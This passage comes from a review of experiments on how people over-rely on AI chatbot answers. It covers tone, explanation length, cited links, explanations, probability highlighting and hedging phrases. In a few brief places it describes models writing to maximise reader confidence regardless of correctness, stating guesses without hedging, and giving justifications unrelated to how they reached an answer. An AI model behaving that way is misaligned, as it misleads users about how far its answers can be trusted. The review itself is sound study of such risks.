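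People who choose to check may already have been more doubtful, so results from the optional button are weaker evidence than results from the compulsory one. The replies were also false, so a check on one, such as the claim about ginger and chemotherapy, could presumably only count against it. To find out whether the tool improves people's judgment or only makes them more cautious, researchers would also need to give people true replies and see whether they still trusted them after checking.

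### Polite wording

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024) gave 196 students a difficult quiz of 30 four-option questions. Of these students, 76 worked alone, 68 had help from a chatbot with a neutral tone and 52 had help from a polite one. The researchers prepared the chatbot's replies in advance, making 21 right and nine wrong. After each question, students learned whether they had answered correctly.

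Earlier research on other kinds of automation had suggested that a curt system can make people comply more, perhaps by lowering their self-confidence. Pak and colleagues therefore expected politeness to make students more cautious. They also found a small improvement they had not expected in students' ability to tell right replies from wrong ones.

In the published results, students with the neutral chatbot chose its right answers 64% of the time and its wrong answers 25% of the time. With the polite chatbot, the figures were 62% and 20%. These percentages appear to be shares of all 30 questions, not of the 21 right replies and the nine wrong ones. The polite group got 69% of the quiz right. If its members had accepted 62% of the right replies and 20% of the wrong ones, they could have scored at most about 67%, even by choosing the correct option every time they rejected a wrong reply. If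 the percentages are shares of all 30 questions, the figures are consistent, and they imply that students accepted about 83% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 67% of the polite one's.

| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right replies accepted, out of 21 | 19.2 (91%) | 18.6 (89%) |
| Wrong replies accepted, out of 9 | 7.5 (83%) | 6.0 (67%) |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.4 | 0.8 |
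| Response bias (c) | −1.2 | −0.8 |

On this reading, the over-reliance rate was 83% with the neutral chatbot, close to the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first study, even though these students received feedback after every question. With polite wording, students lost fewer than one right answer on average and avoided 1.5 wrong ones. After the correction, the effect is larger than Pak and colleagues report, and both groups lean strongly towards accepting the chatbot's answers. Pak and colleagues describe the effect as modest and the students as leaning slightly towards caution because they calculated both measures from the percentages as published.

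Politeness may not be the cause, however. The students with the polite chatbot found the quiz more mentally demanding, and Pak and colleagues suggest that they paid closer attention. The wording of the replies is another possible reason. One question asked who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The right answer is the architect Julia Morgan, but the false reply credited an invented Italian immigrant. The polite version of the false reply ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", while the polite version of the right answer contained no such hint of doubt. If the chatbot that rewrote the replies added similar phrases to other false ones, students may have responded to the doubt rather than the courtesy.

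The polite replies were also eight to ten words longer on average, and the published examples are rather stilted. Starting an encyclopedia-style paragraph with a phrase such as "With respect" could slow a reader down. If so, the experiment may have accidentally tested awkward prose, and its result would support the fluency explanation.

Politeness here also differs from the friendliness of Liao and Sundar's assistant, so the two results do not conflict. Formal politeness may remind students that a machine wrote the text, which they may forget when the tone is casual. Neither team compared the two styles.

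Students rated their trust in the polite chatbot at 5.7 on average and in the neutral one at 6.0, a difference well within the range of chance. As in the experiments of Anderl and colleagues, trust ratings were a poor predictor of which answers people believed.

### Longer explanations

Length is easier to vary on its own than tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's answer to a question and estimate the chance that it was right. The questions were multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

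In the experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with none. The researchers also varied the model's stated confidence, separately from length.

People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long, but they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so people did only slightly better than guessing in both cases. The researchers calculated that the data were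 about four times as likely if explanation length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

Length therefore changed how willing people were to believe an answer, and had no clear effect on how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Shorter answers are a sensible remedy when people are too confident, as they were here. But cutting an explanation would not help readers know which answers to doubt, and with a more accurate model it could make their confidence too low.

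The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the explanations, so their extra confidence had little basis. A physicist might have found a false step in the longer ones. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers and chose the model's 82% of the time. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which scored 52% itself, and 45% with PaLM 2, which scored 47%. When they overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Whether explanations help people check an answer is a separate question from whether a longer reply makes the answer seem more credible.

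Steyvers and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to its answer was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than people's judgments after reading the model's explanation. On the same measure of discrimination, the probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations in a first experiment scored about 0.59 to 0.60. In UC Irvine's announcement (2025), Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

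He and his colleagues suggest that training may be part of the reason. Companies adjust their models according to which replies people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies. This may teach models to write in the way that most raises readers' confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

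Their result also strengthens the suspicion that the language model in the comparison with human advisors was persuasive partly because its messages were longer.

### Ease of reading and the number of answers

None of these experiments varied fluency alone, for instance by adding typing errors to an answer, making it harder to read or rewriting it at a different reading level. Anderl and colleagues' experiments and the Polish experiment kept the wording the same across formats, so smoother prose cannot explain why chat or voice made false claims more credible.

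Anderl and colleagues asked participants how easy the answers were to understand. In the first experiment, the voice scored 5.6 on a seven-point scale, the chat 5.95 and the encyclopedia 5.97. Participants rated the voice hardest to follow but found its answers the most credible. Within the experiments, people who found the answers easier to understand also found them more believable, as the fluency explanation predicts. But this is only a correlation, and someone who likes a text may rate it highly on everything. Anderl and colleagues suggest testing the explanation directly by setting the written answers in a harder-to-read font.

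Warmth is just as hard to isolate. McVerry describes the more effective chatbot as "conversational or personable", which covers friendliness, informality and replies tailored to the user's question. Length often changes with tone, as it did in the polite replies. A friendlier reply may also sound more certain, which matters because phrases such as "I am not sure" strongly lowered belief in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Separating these features would require varying each one independently, as Steyvers and colleagues did with length and stated confidence.

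These experiments also did not vary the number of answers. Each participant saw one text per question, even in the forum format. Of the eighteen studies in a table compiled by Blanchard and colleagues, only Pak and colleagues' experiment varied tone, and none is listed as varying how many answers people saw. The closest is an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which the advice implied the answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out.

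Showing readers several answers would most directly test the idea that a single text hides disagreement. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, and a second model contradicts it on 8 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones. A reader who sees both replies and rejects the chatbot's answer only when the two differ would accept 2 of the 10 wrong answers and reject 5 of the 90 right ones. Her over-reliance rate would be 20% and her under-reliance rate about 6%, even if she knew nothing about the subject. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If both gave the same wrong year for a museum's opening, she would have more reason to believe it than if she had seen only one answer.

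## Experiments that offer sources and explanations for checking

A reader who sees two conflicting answers gets a warning without doing any work, but usually she has to check an answer herself by opening a cited page, searching the web or reading the explanation that comes with it. Several experiments have tested whether people catch errors when they can check answers in these ways.

### Free use of the web

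Yazan and colleagues' experiment came closest to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each beside a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that had already given an answer with working links. Three of the six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other site or AI tool. With their consent, a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memories.

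Participants still over-relied on the chatbot. Based on the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant accepted about 75% of its right answers and 35% of its wrong ones, although both estimates are imprecise.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. The strongest predictor was trust in chatbots. People with high trust were less likely to open other pages and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, although they treat it as something people already had beforehand. Someone who had just looked up three answers and found them wrong may have reported low trust for that reason.

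The chatbot's own links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened, so those who checked its answers did so mainly through their own searches.

The number of ordinary pages a person opened did not predict accuracy, but the number of other AI sources they used, including chatbots and AI summaries, did. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with another AI tool as an alternative to web search, but the evidence for this advice is weak. The link appears across all answers and among right answers alone, but not reliably among wrong ones, so consulting another AI may have helped people accept answers that were already right. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they used more than usual, which looks more like a difference between people than a benefit of checking.

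The choice of questions also made web search less useful for catching errors. The researchers wrote five of the six questions themselves, on subjects where sources conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same error.

Some of the questions are also ambiguous. One asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer is 2009, for France, and the chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. They concede that 2000 would be right on a slightly different reading, yet a participant who searched carefully and settled on it would count as over-reliant. On a question about plant biodiversity, they counted Colombia as correct and Venezuela as wrong, although a Wikipedia list ranks Venezuela higher.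 With only six questions, one or two ambiguous ones can noticeably change the results.

The experiment also tested warmth. Half of the participants had a chatbot that gave the same answers in a friendlier form, with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis, and an offer to explore the topic further. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, raising estimated acceptance from about 35% to 53%. The estimated increase in the odds of accepting a right answer was almost as large, raising acceptance from about 75% to 85%. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was statistically reliable, but the effect on right answers only just missed the usual threshold. Warmth therefore seems to have shifted response bias, making people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Liao and Sundar's experiment had left open whether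 warmth has this effect.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

People in that experiment could check in any way they liked, so it can't show which kind of help makes a difference. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues varied the help in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked the sources and realised that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong. There were 11 cases in which people gave a right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, and in 7 of them they had checked sources.

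In the main experiment, 308 Americans answered eight questions with two options each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both the explanation and the links. The researchers asked participants not to search for themselves. The table gives the share of answers that people accepted, and d' and c calculated from those shares.

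| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

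Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links to sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people had both links and explanations, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they had neither.

Adding an explanation to links can raise people's overall accuracy even though they miss more of the system's errors. With links alone, people were right 73.4% of the time when Theta was right and 31.8% when it was wrong. With links and an explanation, the figures were 79.9% and 23.1%. If an AI system were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be right about 69% of the time with links alone and 74% with both. Links alone would give higher accuracy only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time.

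Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but when Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not.

Opening links may not explain the whole benefit. When Theta was wrong, people were right about 27% of the time with links and 20% without, a gain of 8 points before rounding. If opening links gave people a 13-point advantage in a quarter of the cases, that would account for only about 3 of those points. Perhaps some people benefited from links they did not open, or those who opened links would have done worse than average without them. Kim and colleagues can't settle this, because people chose whether to click.

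Over-reliance was also lower when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions where they arose may simply have been easier to doubt. People still accepted most of the answers with contradictory explanations, although the researchers expected most readers to be able to notice the problem.

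Readers may also mistake an explanation for an account of how the AI reached its answer. Nine of the 16 people who thought aloud interpreted ChatGPT's supporting details this way in at least some cases. A language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it produced the answer, and a user cannot detect this by reading the justification.

### A full article, selected passages or an AI's opinion

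Readers given a link must still find the relevant paragraph themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing readers that paragraph, or an AI's explanation, works better than giving them the whole document. They asked 162 Americans to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong. One wrong answer placed a study of the capercaillie, a large woodland bird, in Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

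One group had the full article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as the best matches for the answer. The last group saw an explanation written by a language model. The groups judged between 81% and 86% of the answers correctly, with no reliable difference between them, but they reached those scores in very different ways. The shares and signal-detection measures below are calculated from the study's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

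| Aid | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25 | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.2 |

People with the AI explanation accepted nearly every right answer and missed most of the wrong ones. They could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the other groups, and differed mainly in being much more inclined to accept an answer. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest accuracy, at about 92%, but would also have let through six errors per hundred answers, compared with about three for the group given the full article and two for the group given the paragraphs.

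For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy was about the same with all three aids. But for lists and summaries, such as a study's main finding, people with the full article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs a separate test.

Explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers. Those who read explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those who read the full article and 4.3 for those who read the paragraphs. Participants rated the explanations themselves no more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article.

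The way the explanations were produced and described to participants weakens the comparison. The researchers prompted the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes rejected a wrong one anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had reason to treat a one-sided defence as an independent check. A model asked neutrally whether the article supported each answer might have flagged many of the errors. Like Kim and colleagues' study, the experiment used explanations written to support an answer. It is good evidence about explanations of that kind, but much weaker evidence about AI fact-checkers.

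Irons and colleagues also excluded articles on which people had barely opened the aid, so their results come from people who used it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, never opened a link.

### An explanation for one side or for both

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had people check claims with ChatGPT or with Wikipedia passages. The experiment, which Yazan and colleagues mention in their review, also tested giving people both and having ChatGPT argue both sides. The 80 participants, 16 in each of five conditions, each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims came from a collection of statements people had written to try to fool others.

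GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations using the ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, and it reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. In the two-sided condition, it wrote one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where the one-sided explanation was right and claims where it was wrong.

| Aid | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
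|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanations | 73% | 56% |

People averaged 74% accuracy with explanations and 73% with passages, but they took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it were less accurate than people who had no help.

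Showing passages alongside the explanation did not solve the problem. People who saw both spent about 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than people who saw only the passages, so they were probably reading the evidence. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for the passages-only group. With 16 people per group, that gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a verdict can influence how people read the evidence shown with it.

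Two-sided explanations, which argued both for and against a claim, reduced over-reliance. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim by inventing a fact. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting text repeated that he was third, while the opposing text correctly put him fifth. Readers without other knowledge had to decide which text sounded better, and the most common approach was to judge the strength of the two arguments.

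Si and colleagues also asked people how they had reached their decisions. When people saw only a wrong explanation and still answered correctly, their most common reason, at 41%, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it. When people also had passages and answered correctly despite a wrong explanation, they relied on the passages in 64% of cases and on contradictions in 16%.

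### Lower costs and ready-made verdicts

These results fit the idea that an aid helps when it makes checking easier and harms when it gives the reader a conclusion. Paragraphs from the source shorten the search but leave the decision to the reader, while a one-sided explanation may replace both. Irons and colleagues point to a similar pattern in earlier research on automation, where automating the gathering of information usually improves people's performance but automating the decision makes them worse at detecting errors.

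The earlier formula for when a check is worth the time, k ÷ (p × s), allows a comparison of the three aids. With the full article, a check takes 46 seconds (k), 30% of the answers are wrong (p) and a check catches 74% of the errors (s), so checking pays when an error would waste more than about 3.5 minutes. With the three paragraphs, the threshold drops to 2.3 minutes. With the AI explanation, it is 3.5 minutes again. Each check was about 45% quicker than with the full article, but it also caught about 45% fewer errors, so the saving disappeared. (The times cover only correct judgments, and the formula ignores the cost of rejecting right answers.)

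An explanation also seems to make people less inclined to check an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people wanted to ask a follow-up question after 65% of the wrong answers that came alone and 28% of those that came with an explanation. This supports Blanchard and colleagues' suggestion that explanations make answers feel complete.

Contradictions fit the account too, because a reader who spots one has checked the answer without opening another page. An explanation can therefore help if it includes details the reader can test. Asking a model for the population figures behind a claim about Brazil gives the reader numbers to check the claim with, whereas asking it to sound convincing does not.

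This explanation is less certain than the individual findings. People rejected more right answers with the paragraphs from Irons and colleagues than with the full article, so part of the paragraphs' advantage in helping people catch errors came from general caution. The two-sided explanations of Si and colleagues removed the single verdict, but also doubled the text and introduced false arguments against true claims. A cleaner test would show everyone the same evidence, add a verdict for half of them, and separately vary how long the evidence takes to find.

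### Citations that do not support the answer

A citation makes a claim easier to check only if the cited page bears on that claim, and the audit by Agnoli and colleagues suggests that cited pages often do not. A poor citation could still make an answer look well researched to someone who never opens it.

Kim and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since all their links led to real and relevant pages. Two of their results make it plausible. Wrong answers with no explanation scored 3.9 out of 7 for how well they were justified when they came with links and 2.8 without them, and 29 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer because it gave no sources. People left the links unopened in about three-quarters of cases, so an irrelevant page with a respectable address would usually have looked just as good.

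Quotations may have a similar effect, because they give the impression that somebody has already done the checking. In the study by Si and colleagues, one of the most common reasons people gave for following an explanation was that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages. They said this even of explanations in which the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

People react differently when they read the evidence and find that it does not match the answer. In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, the wrong answers were invented, so the three paragraphs shown beside them could not support them. Participants accepted only about 19% of these answers. But they were looking for errors, and the paragraphs were one click away in a side panel. Someone looking up a museum's opening hours is unlikely to read so carefully. Problems with links can also make people less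 confident. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, this happened to one participant after some links failed to open or led to pages without the relevant information.

Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation.

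Researchers could measure the effect of poor citations by showing people the same wrong answer with no links, with links to irrelevant pages, or with links to pages that contradict it, and recording who opens them. If people who opened nothing accepted the answer more often with irrelevant links than with none, the links would be making it more credible without being read. If people who read the contradicting pages still accepted the answer, making sources easier to reach would not be enough to help them catch the error.

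## Experiments that highlight uncertainty, warn users or make them think first

Links help only the readers who open them, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. Designers can try to direct readers' attention by colouring doubtful figures, including statements of uncertainty in answers, warning that the AI makes mistakes, or adding a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. Any of these may help people reject wrong answers, but it may also lead them to reject right ones, take longer or lose patience with the tool.

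### Colouring doubtful figures

After comparing an AI tool with a search engine, Spatharioti and colleagues ran a second SUV experiment in which all 120 participants used the same AI tool. Each participant chose between two SUVs three times. One group saw the tool's answers in plain text, a second saw the measurements highlighted in red or green, and a third saw only the red highlights.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and gives every possible next token a probability before one is chosen. The researchers turned the model's probabilities into colours in three steps.

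1. They took the probability that the model had given to each number it wrote. For 47.2 they used the probability of "47", and for 0.248 that of "248".
2. If the probability was 50% or lower, they coloured the number red.
3. If it was higher, they coloured the number green, or left it plain for the group that saw only red.

They used GPT-3, an older model than the GPT-3.5 of their first experiment, because they could not get these probabilities for GPT-3.5.

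On the first two choices, where the model's figures were mostly right, the three groups were about equally accurate, so the colours did not lead people to reject correct answers. On the third choice, where the model's first reply often contained wrong figures, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right SUV, compared with 58% of those who saw red and green and 53% of those who saw only red. With about 40 people in each group, the gap between the two coloured versions could easily be due to chance.

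The colours worked by prompting people to ask a second question. In the plain-text group, 19 people began the second and third choices by asking for the whole comparison at once, and only 2 of them asked a useful follow-up question on either choice. All 19 were right on the second choice and wrong on the third. Among people who saw colours, 5 of the 24 who began the second choice this way asked a follow-up question (about 21%). On the third choice, when red figures were likely to appear, 15 of 31 did (about 48%).

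The researchers designed the task so that the colours would be useful. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements before every question except the first one in the third choice. Errors therefore tended to appear where GPT-3 had not been given the measurements, with a low probability and a red highlight, and anyone who asked again got the right figures. An ordinary chatbot might highlight a wrong figure in green, or repeat it when asked again. The experiment shows how people respond to useful highlighting, but it did not test how often highlighting would be useful in an ordinary chatbot.

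The colours added some time to the task. On the third choice, people asked an average of 3.6 questions with both colours and 3.0 with red only, compared with 2.2 with plain text. They also rated the search experience slightly lower, at 3.7 and 3.9 out of 5 compared with 4.2, though these differences could be due to chance. People who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, which suggests that the colours made them think about reliability.

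### What an imperfect flag leaves unmarked

Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 90 wrong, the error rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews in February 2026. A hypothetical flag marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 54 | 36 |
| Right answers | 91 | 819 |
| Total | 145 | 855 |
| Share that is wrong | 37% | 4% |

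Most of the marked answers are right, because right answers are much more common to begin with. The flag is still useful because more than one in three marked answers is wrong, compared with one in eleven of all answers. If a check takes 2 minutes and catches 8 errors in 10, then by the earlier formula (k ÷ (p × s)), checking a marked answer saves time on average when an error would waste more than about 7 minutes. Without the flag, the threshold would be about 28 minutes.

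For an unmarked answer, the threshold rises to about 59 minutes, so a sensible reader will check fewer of these answers, even though they include 36 errors. If she catches every marked error and accepts everything else, her over-reliance rate is 40% (36 ÷ 90). That is much better than the 80% of wrong answers that people accepted in Shaw and Nave's first study when they consulted the assistant, but slightly worse than the 35% that Yazan and colleagues estimated for people who could search the web freely. A flag can therefore make careful readers miss more errors if they rely on it instead of their own checks.

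Green highlights could add to this risk, since readers may think green means somebody has confirmed the figure. Spatharioti and colleagues could not observe much of this effect because most of the wrong figures in their experiment had low probabilities.

### What the probability of a token measures

The probability a model assigns to a token measures how likely that piece of text is to follow the text before it, according to the model. This is related to truth, because models usually assign high probability to the right words for facts that appeared often in their training data, but probability and truth don't always match.

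For example, a model asked about the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats down could give a high probability to the seats-up figure, which presumably appears on many web pages. If the model then correctly calculated a ratio from that wrong figure, the ratio could also get a high probability because it follows from the text so far. A model might also give low probabilities to both "about" and "roughly", although the choice between them makes no difference to the meaning.

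Spatharioti and colleagues warn that token probabilities don't necessarily match the chance that an answer is right, and that the mismatch can grow when companies adjust a model to human preferences. They also cite research by Vasconcelos and colleagues on programming tools, in which highlighting code that a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting code the model had given a low probability.

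Steyvers and colleagues found that models' probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but a model can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. If a model gave 99% to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones, the ranking would be perfect, yet a system that marked answers below 50% in red would never mark any. The models they tested are also older than the ones most people now use, so the results are a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026. A company that wants to colour answers by probability would have to check each new model's probabilities against known answers and set the threshold again.

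One alternative is semantic entropy, a method by Farquhar and colleagues that Blanchard and colleagues highlight. It has a model answer the same question several times and measures how much the meanings of its answers vary, so a choice between "about" and "roughly" doesn't count as uncertainty. It doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

How much text each mark covers also seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on single tokens with marks on whole relations (a claimed link between two things, such as a drug and a side effect). People agreed with the AI more, and were more confident in their own answers, with token marks than with relation marks. The effect of the marks on confidence did not depend on whether the AI was right. Scattered marks on single words may reassure people about the rest of the text without showing them which claim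 to doubt.

### Answers that say "I'm not sure"

A model can also express doubt in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues tested how the phrase introducing a model's answer to a trivia question affected how often people would rely on that answer instead of looking it up.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
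| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People responded to the phrases in an almost all-or-nothing way, and hardly anyone relied on an answer that began with open doubt. The phrase "I would answer it's" expresses no particular confidence, yet about two-thirds of people relied on answers that used it. This makes language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, which the paper also studies, a more serious problem. If a model seldom hedges, its guesses look like its well-founded answers, and readers treat both as fairly safe.

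Because readers react so strongly, nearly all of them may also disregard a correct answer that begins with "I'm not sure", at least when looking it up is easy. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

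Microsoft bases this advice on a 2024 experiment led by Sunnie Kim, who also led the later experiment on links and explanations. In it, 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers hedged answers at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The table gives the study's estimates, with d' and c calculated from them.

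| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.9 | −0.5 |

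Within each group, hedges made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. The first-person hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 points and of right answers by 3. The impersonal hedge lowered them by 15 and 12. Hedges did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and could hardly have done so, because they carried no information about which answers were right.

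People in the first-person group also accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% among people who never saw a hedge. This goes against the worry that people will assume unhedged answers are safe. Reading "I'm not sure" a few times may have made people more careful with every answer. They reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. The comparison between 56% and 67% is rough because the two estimates come from separate calculations, and the group that saw impersonal hedges showed no such benefit.

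Wrong AI answers made people less accurate even when the answers were hedged. People without AI got 65% of the questions the AI got wrong right, while people who saw a hedged wrong answer got about half right. People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system. Their intention to use it averaged 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among people who saw no hedges and 3.4 among those who saw impersonal hedges.

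Hedges should work better if they appear where the model is likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues tested this by matching the model's stated confidence to its actual accuracy, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

A newer experiment shows how much the placement of hedges matters. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted or rejected moves that an AI suggested on a board. One version with hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points compared with a similar version without them, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In a "self-hedged" version, the model apparently decided where to hedge. People judged the two hedging versions about equally unsure, but they accepted 13.8 points more wrong moves from the self-hedged one. A measure of how well their choices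 separated right moves from wrong ones was also 27.3 points lower. If that measure is the gap between the right and wrong moves that people accepted, they also accepted about 13 points fewer right ones. An assistant can therefore express a suitable amount of uncertainty overall and still mislead people about which advice to doubt.

### A disclaimer, red highlights and an unstated answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, compared three remedies in one experiment. They asked 400 Americans to each answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in a jar from each of two photographs. Participants first answered on their own, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice in advance so good and bad advice were equally common, and paid a bonus for accuracy.

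One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it. A second also saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw words in dark red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The last group read an argument or calculation that left out the final answer, so they had to work it out themselves.

The researchers looked only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, since otherwise there was nothing to decide. They then calculated a ratio:

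appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The ratio can rise simply because people become more cautious. The warning in the invented example at the start would raise it from 1.5 to 2.7 without making the user any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Remedy | Logic questions | Beans in a jar | Cost to users |
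|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Less bad advice followed and more good advice followed; the ratio rose reliably | No reliable gain in the ratio | A short sentence to read |
| Red and pink highlights | Less bad advice followed, but apparently less good advice too | People became reluctant to adopt good advice fully | Lower ratings of the advice |
| Unstated answer | Less bad advice followed, but apparently less good advice too | Less bad advice followed, but also less good advice by the loosest definition of following | Much more time |

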